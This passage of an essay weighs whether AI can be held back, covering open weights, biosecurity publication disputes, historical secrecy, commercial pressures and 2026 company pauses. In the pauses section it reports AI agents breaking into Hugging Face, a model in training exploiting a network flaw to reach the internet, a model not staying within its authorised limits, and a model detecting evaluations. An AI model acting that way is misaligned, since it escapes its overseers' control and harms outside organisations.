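Chinese and American developers were still publishing model weights at the end of 2026. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called the world's largest open-weight model to date. In November, the company released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Both outlets are official Chinese media, and their praise suggests that Beijing still approves of open release.

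Alibaba, however, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* adds that the company promised smaller open versions. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from 2025, as closed too.

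In the United States, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released open models in early October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Amazon had presented its first open-weight model by early December, UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports. Nvidia plans to release the first of its Nemotron 4 models in early 2027. The strongest American models remain closed.

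Some Chinese developers now try to limit the dangers of their models before they publish them. Ding and Anderson write that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of their latest models, and that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. The effect of this selective restraint is uncertain. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous material on hacking and still produced a model that scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark.

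Chinese export rules may also limit what companies can publish. In October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of any model that passes one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists these as 10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 had passed the parameter threshold, and none appeared to have reached the training threshold.

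China's draft AI export rules exempt technology that is already public, so companies have an incentive to publish before the rules take effect. The draft would also simplify procedures for exporting open-source AI, including through automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Officials could therefore leave open release almost untouched or use the rules to stop the release of the largest models.

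Companies publish model weights partly for commercial reasons. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, notes that open weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. A company that publishes weights to reach more users may stop once it has enough capacity or a lead to protect, although it cannot recall what it has already released.

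### Bird flu and horsepox

Biologists have had similar disputes over papers. H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a virus that carried H5N1 genes and spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. They argued that the results would help health authorities recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, while critics feared an accident or an attack.

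In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to print the conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the work. The following month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and they later extended the pause to about a year. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

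The board changed its mind partly because the revised text showed that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early accounts had suggested. Officials had also found no practical way to give the omitted details only to scientists who needed them. And Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board advised on the paper.

The dispute delayed publication by several months but kept nothing secret permanently. The researchers' pause on experiments was easier to maintain because few laboratories did this work and their leaders knew one another. Governments also had legal powers. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final paper to *Science*.

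The second dispute concerned horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe no longer exists in nature. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had built the virus from DNA they ordered by mail. They wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and Lederman's company, Tonix, paid for the work, which reportedly cost about $100,000.

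Critics, including the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, replied that safer vaccines already existed and that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Evans answered that this had obviously been possible since 2002, when another group made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. But poxviruses are much larger and harder to make, so a worked example could still save an imitator time. The journal's committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

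Evans said that *Science* and *Nature Communications* turned the paper down, though not necessarily for safety reasons. Journals face the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described, because a paper appears if a single journal thinks it worth printing. Authors can also post it online. A funder or laboratory that reviews a project before the work starts has more influence, because there is no result yet to suppress.

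### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers can publish a biological AI model but leave dangerous material out of its training data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released with open weights in February 2025, was trained on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on them. EvolutionaryScale took a similar precaution with the open version of its protein model, ESM3. But such measures are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

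James Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether further training could undo the exclusion of human-infecting viruses from Evo 2's training data. They trained the model on sequences from 110 such viruses, and its predictions improved even for viruses that were not among the 110. They also tested how well it could identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. It scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The further training restored part of the missing ability, but a score of 0.6 is weak, and the tests did not show that the model could design a working virus.

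Excluding data from training may work better for language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, although they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

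Both methods depend on how hard the missing data is to find. Public databases hold the genomes of many human viruses, so someone with open weights and some expertise can put back the data the developer left out. Unpublished data, such as a laboratory's measurements of how mutations change a virus, would be harder to restore.

### Fission and public cryptography

Physicists have kept important results secret before. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it reported in *Nature* that each fission released several neutrons, enough in principle to sustain a chain reaction. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the military possibilities.

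A second attempt to restrict publication succeeded after war had begun. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper on element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for American journals to refer papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask authors to postpone them. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors could wait without losing credit for being first. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a paper on their discovery of plutonium in early 1941, and it was published in 1946.

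The secrecy may have misled the German project. Enrico Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, and at Szilard's urging they did not publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was not pure enough and concluded that graphite would not work. The project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies then supplied far more than the journals could have.

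The US government had much less success holding back cryptography, the mathematics of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The next year an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, warned the engineers' association IEEE that presenting such work might violate arms-export law. Researchers presented it anyway. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions but lifted them within months, after protests. Some authors later volunteered their papers for NSA review, but the field kept growing. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its export limits on encryption.

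Secrecy had already failed in Britain without a leak. Between 1970 and 1974, three mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, but outsiders rediscovered the ideas within a few years.

The physicists studying fission in 1940 were a small group with a common enemy, and anyone who read their papers still needed an enormous industrial plant to make a bomb. Cryptographers needed only mathematics and an ordinary computer, and businesses wanted to buy the result. Training a frontier AI model is closer to the fission case, because a rival who learns the method must still obtain the chips. Published model weights are closer to the encryption program PGP, since anyone with suitable hardware can use them.

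### When publication helps the defence

Some secrets are not worth keeping even if it is possible to keep them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether a publication does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. Their answer depends on several factors:

- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
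- how well attackers and defenders can understand and apply it;
- how much additional effort goes into finding a defence once the danger is public;
- whether an effective defence exists;
- how difficult it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws have traditionally met these conditions well. A researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw, the manufacturer repairs it and sends out an update, and publication encourages users to install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work, since no update can stop people from believing a convincing fake message.

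Even for software, AI may now be making publication more useful to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so attackers could use them to find flaws that were still unpatched. A software maker can reduce this risk by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

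Open models can also help defenders. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The platform's head, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They disagree about who can apply the knowledge and how quickly a defence reaches those who need it, which are Shevlane and Dafoe's second and last factors.

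Biological defences are usually slow to deliver. Health authorities can add a newly published mutation to their surveillance within days, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months or years. Effective smallpox vaccines exist, yet most people born since the 1970s have never received one. The case for publishing a paper in full when it describes how to make a pathogen more dangerous is therefore weak, unless defenders can use the details sooner than an attacker could.

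## Profit as a reason companies will not stop

According to the argument from profit, the rewards of AI are so large that a company that pauses will lose its customers, investors and researchers to competitors. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, argues that every week one company holds back gives its rivals a week to release a better model, so none wants to slow down first, even if all agree that a slowdown would be safer. She expects a pause to put a company further behind as AI takes over AI research, because a rival's systems might then do several months' work in one month.

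The argument depends more on competition than on how much profit is at stake. A company with no competitors could delay a product for a year and still earn most of the profit, but a company with several competitors may lose its customers to them.

### The money at stake

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. It contains the most detailed financial accounts so far of a company whose main business is frontier models. Most of the figures below come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. The details of the cloud contracts come from a Wall Street Journal report on an earlier draft, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. The valuation comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*.

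| Anthropic's finances | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | Prospectus |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press reports of what the company told investors |
| Spending on computing, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Prospectus |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | $131.7 billion | Prospectus |
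| Cloud contracts it cannot cancel | About $450 billion | Draft seen by the Wall Street Journal |
| Value of the company, late October 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Unnamed investors, reported by Reuters |

The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because notes convertible into its shares rose in value along with the company. The operating loss was $693 million, so the business roughly broke even.

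Two other figures support the argument that a pause is expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that stops releasing models would therefore soon be selling products that customers consider out of date. The computing contracts also run whether or not it has anything new to sell. Spread evenly over the seven to ten years they cover, $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so the contracts would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it. (Published totals for the commitments range from $266 billion to about $800 billion, depending on the period and on which contracts they include.)

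However, Anthropic's cash would cover two to three years of those payments, so it could survive a delay of some months. Its shareholders would also find it hard to punish the company for delaying. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely. The pressure on Anthropic to keep going comes mainly from competitors.

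### Safety policies under competition

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always be planning one level ahead. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but had not fully defined ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

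Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, was a larger retreat. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The 2025 change might have been an honest correction of an early plan, but the 2026 version explicitly made restraint depend on competition.

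OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, allows for the same pressure. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust the safeguards it requires. Rodriguez paraphrases this as saying that OpenAI may cut corners if someone else does, but she leaves out the conditions. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

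If every developer followed this clause, none could use it to undercut the rest, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the others. But a single careless developer without such a rule could lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to its own level. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competition to weaken its commitments, but not that OpenAI has used the permission.

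According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. The model detected that it was being tested in about half of their tests.

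### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the same year, both companies held back work that they expected to be profitable.

| Company | What it held back | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
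| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, after an incident on 20 September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's August pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face and it found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many other projects involving Astra or hacking also stopped until they met a stricter security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework and one it had never given a model before.

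The September halt began after a model in training exploited a flaw in network settings to get limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new requirements slow its releases. The monitoring they require also adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

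OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop, since another break-in by its agents could have led to lawsuits and driven customers away. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. He says the aim is to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes an experimental rule that Anthropic has adopted. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the rule sets the company back by less than two weeks.

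Competitors did not wait when a company paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's 11-day halt. Two competitors then released models during Anthropic's own delay. OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, on 5 November (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*), and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

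Yet the companies that held back were not replaced. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, when it was still withholding Mythos from general release. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when OpenAI paused twice. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the quality of Astra. These figures don't measure how much revenue restraint cost, because Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had sold Mythos. But they are evidence against the strong version of the argument, that any pause is fatal, though they don't settle what a year-long pause would do.

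### The case against taking the delays seriously

The newsletter Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. The six-week delay is short compared with the four months for which it held back Mythos. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts as safety research and what counts as work on capabilities. Amodei announced both measures on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, and the share price rose by about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches concedes that some of the rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day.

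A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a sham pause.

The prospectus helps to test these criticisms. Five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It therefore made the decision before the listing, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that there was some delay. But Anthropic told investors that the delay was to protect the weights from theft. That makes the benefit for alignment harder to judge, and a company might take this precaution purely to protect its most valuable property.

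The prospectus also offers less hope of a longer pause. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The delay is therefore probably real but small, and it does not commit Anthropic to developing AI more slowly.

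Outside inspectors could settle some of these doubts. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them is METR, which measures what AI systems can do and had already spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz thinks companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, largely to protect their intellectual property.

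### How profit limits the spread

The profit motive slows the spread of AI in several ways, including by encouraging companies to protect their intellectual property. A company has reason to keep its methods secret, guard its model's weights, watch for distillation and refuse access to suspicious customers. These precautions also keep the model from some of the people who would misuse it.

Fear of liability also restrains companies. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that it is still unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and whether contracts that limit liability will hold up. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that its insurance may not cover the claims it could face. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care,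 even if they have complied with every safety law.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion, and nothing if nobody can trace the harm to its model. It will therefore spend too little on prevention even if it calculates correctly.

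Companies also abandon unprofitable technologies, as they did with many planned nuclear power stations. The Dutch company uniQure developed Glybera, the first gene therapy approved in the European Union. Few people had the disease it treated, and almost nobody would pay the price of about €1 million per patient, so uniQure let the approval lapse in 2017 after only one patient had received it commercially.

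### Medicines and synthetic DNA

The pharmaceutical industry makes large profits under much stricter rules than AI developers face. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. The trials take years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. But no competitor can skip the trials and sell first, so a company does not lose the market by testing carefully.

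The law also rewards companies that complete the approval process. Once the agency approves a biological medicine, it must wait twelve years before approving a copy that relies on the original company's evidence. Patents give inventors a further monopoly, usually for 20 years from the date they apply, in return for publishing how the invention works. Established drug companies have good reason to defend both protections. Neither would do much to stop a criminal, who does not need approval and can ignore a patent.

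Makers of synthetic DNA have a commercial incentive to skip safety screening, because it protects the public but adds to the supplier's costs and slightly delays legitimate orders. Screening involves comparing each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Several large suppliers agreed to do this when they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, but screening has remained largely voluntary.

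As gene prices fall, suppliers have more incentive to skip screening. Suppose that one order in twenty needs a review costing $60, an average of $3 per order. When a gene cost $3,000, screening would have added 0.1% to the price. At $150, it adds 2%, a cost that a supplier outside the consortium can avoid. A legal duty on every supplier to screen would remove that advantage, as drug approval does for medicines, at least in the countries that enforced it.

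### When a company can afford to hold back

A company can hold back most easily when a rule also binds its rivals. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days where Anthropic now waits 14. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market can bear such costs more easily than a newcomer, so the rule would also protect Anthropic's position. Drug approval also protects established companies, and few people would abolish it, so this objection is a reason to examine the rule's details. A stronger objection is that Anthropic was promoting a much weaker bill in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

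The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the closest thing to a common rule in 2026. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signatories include most of the American companies that could take one another's place if one stopped, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Controls and audits also do not limit the pace of development, so a company that slows down has no assurance that the other signatories will do the same.

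Without a rule, a company that is ahead can still delay by giving up part of its lead. Anthropic did so with Mythos, and Amodei estimated that the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. He also considers six weeks substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a lead therefore allows short delays but not a pause of years, and a company that trails has no lead to give up.

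Restraint can also be profitable if it attracts customers and staff. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei is describing his own company's success, so his account needs independent support.

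Customers are also likely to pay more for precautions that protect themselves than for those that mainly protect strangers. A business will pay for an AI agent that does not delete its files or leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop another customer from making a pathogen. Researchers may give more weight to strangers' safety when choosing an employer, and a company has to take their preferences seriously while researchers are scarce.

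## What counts as holding a technology back

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks or months. Countries have held technologies back for decades, so their history is a better test of the fourth premise, that no actor can offset rivalry, open research and profit.

Restraint has so far meant not developing, publishing, selling or using a technology although there is an incentive to do so. To count as evidence against the inevitability claim, a historical case should meet three conditions:

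- Whoever held back had a real incentive to go ahead.
- The technology was feasible, or ordinary effort would probably have made it so.
- Concern about harm explains the decision, and cost or technical failure alone does not.

The weather control that von Neumann expected does not meet the feasibility condition, since nobody knew how to do it. Glybera, the gene therapy that uniQure dropped because almost nobody would pay for it, does not meet the last condition. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly distinguishes pauses that outsiders impose from slowdowns that occur because progress has become technically harder.

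Restraint can take several forms:

| Kind of restraint | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Go ahead later than they could have | Deliberate infection of volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines |
| Confinement | Allow some uses and forbid others | Genetically modified crops in the European Union |
| Abandonment | Give up a technology they already use | Nuclear power in Italy |
| Permanent ban | Forbid a technology with no end date | Chlorofluorocarbons |

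These cases test whether people can hold a technology back for decades. They leave open Bostrom's conjecture about which technologies will eventually be developed, because even a ban with no end date may be lifted one day.

Abandoning a technology rarely destroys the knowledge behind it. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2011 that no kind of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide, and *Technically Lost*, an essay that tests his claim, finds very few exceptions. But the practical ability to make something can fade in little more than a decade. NASA still had the blueprints for the F-1 engine, which powered its moon rockets, but in 2013 engineers had to redesign it almost entirely because each engine had undocumented quirks and many of the parts and tools no longer existed.

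### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This definition is narrower than the three conditions above because it excludes, for example, a company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. As of October 2023, AI Impacts had listed three finished studies in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, along with eleven plausible cases it had not investigated, including airships, fracking and recreational drugs.

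Matthijs Maas's survey covers more cases and applies a looser standard. In a forum post as MMMaas, he put the total at about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, at least from use, but he also includes delays of every kind. One of his cases is the flying shuttle, which nobody introduced until 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. In another, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In a third, a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

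Many of these cases fail at least one condition. Nobody resisted the flying shuttle, because nobody had thought of it, and Maas does not suggest that fear of harm ended OGAS. In other cases, the motives were mixed. In the 1960s, the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals and then abandoned the project. Astronomers had objected, but communications satellites were also making the needles unnecessary. Maas accepts that these motives are hard to separate. He finds real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases".

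In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a co-founder of AI Impacts, uses cases like these to argue that AI is not unstoppable and that slowing a technology down would not be a radical step. She lists valuable technologies that she guesses people have slowed drastically because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and much medical research. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She adds that countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar limits without a formal agreement.

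Grace also thinks people overestimate economic incentives. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Fleming had found penicillin hard to purify, and nobody feared it, so the delay was not restraint. The example supports only her narrower point that a huge potential benefit does not guarantee quick development. A list of slowed technologies also cannot show how often concern about harm prevails, and Grace does not claim that it can.

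### Geoengineering

Jeffrey Heninger wrote AI Impacts' three finished studies, published in March 2023. One of them, *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering*, covers one method of cooling the planet, spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

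Opposition to geoengineering began with a taboo among scientists against publishing on it, which kept the number of papers to one or two a year until 2006. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year.

Outdoor experiments have faced two further obstacles. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and the reports they write for the UN climate panel do not recommend experiments, so governments rarely fund any. Environmental groups also campaign against individual projects, often alongside Indigenous groups. In 2021, for example, a Harvard team called off a balloon flight over northern Sweden after the Saami Council objected. Without experiments, governments have little evidence that the method is safe, and none has tried it.

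Geoengineering is a doubtful case because it is unclear who had the incentive. Most of the trillions in benefits would go to the world as a whole. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, while an oil company would gain little and a coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with dykes. Skeptical Science, a climate education website, also warns that whoever started spraying would risk "owning the weather", because it would be hard to prove that a late monsoon in India had another cause. A government that holds back to avoid such blame is partly protecting itself, so its restraint does not fit AI Impacts' own definition well.

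The restraint is also weakening, and the taboo may only have delayed geoengineering. According to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulfur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022. The quantities were tiny and Mexico soon announced a ban, but the company had not needed anyone's permission. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) report that interest in geoengineering is growing as climate change gets worse, and in 2025 the British research agency ARIA agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

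### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test, because countries with access to the same technology made different choices. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) compares several of them. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and shut down the last one in April 2023.

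The United States kept its nuclear reactors but almost stopped building new ones. Local protesters defeated a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and the antinuclear movement spread from there. Regulators then tightened the safety rules repeatedly, sometimes while a reactor was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

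Heninger estimates what the United States has given up by supposing that a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear power instead of coal. The switch would save $16 billion a year if nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths.

The result depends heavily on the assumed price. One estimate puts American nuclear power at about $150 per megawatt-hour, 80% of it for construction. At South Korean construction costs, which are a quarter as high, the price would fall to 0.2 × $150 + 0.8 × $150 ÷ 4 = $60, against $70–160 for coal. But natural gas costs only $40–70, so replacing gas would save little money, and it would prevent about 2,000 deaths, compared with 20,000 for replacing coal.

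The figures for Germany are based on actual plant closures. AI Impacts cites economists who found that closing half of the country's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The closures avoided waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

Germany and Italy meet all three conditions, since their voters and governments gave up a working technology mainly because they feared accidents. In the American case, it is less clear whether the cause was restraint or ordinary commercial failure. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes large reactors in the West as very risky investments that utilities have learned to avoid. Safety rules caused part of the cost, though Heninger cannot say whether activists intended them to. Companies that build few reactors also never learn to build them cheaply, so restraint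 in one decade can look like commercial failure in the next.

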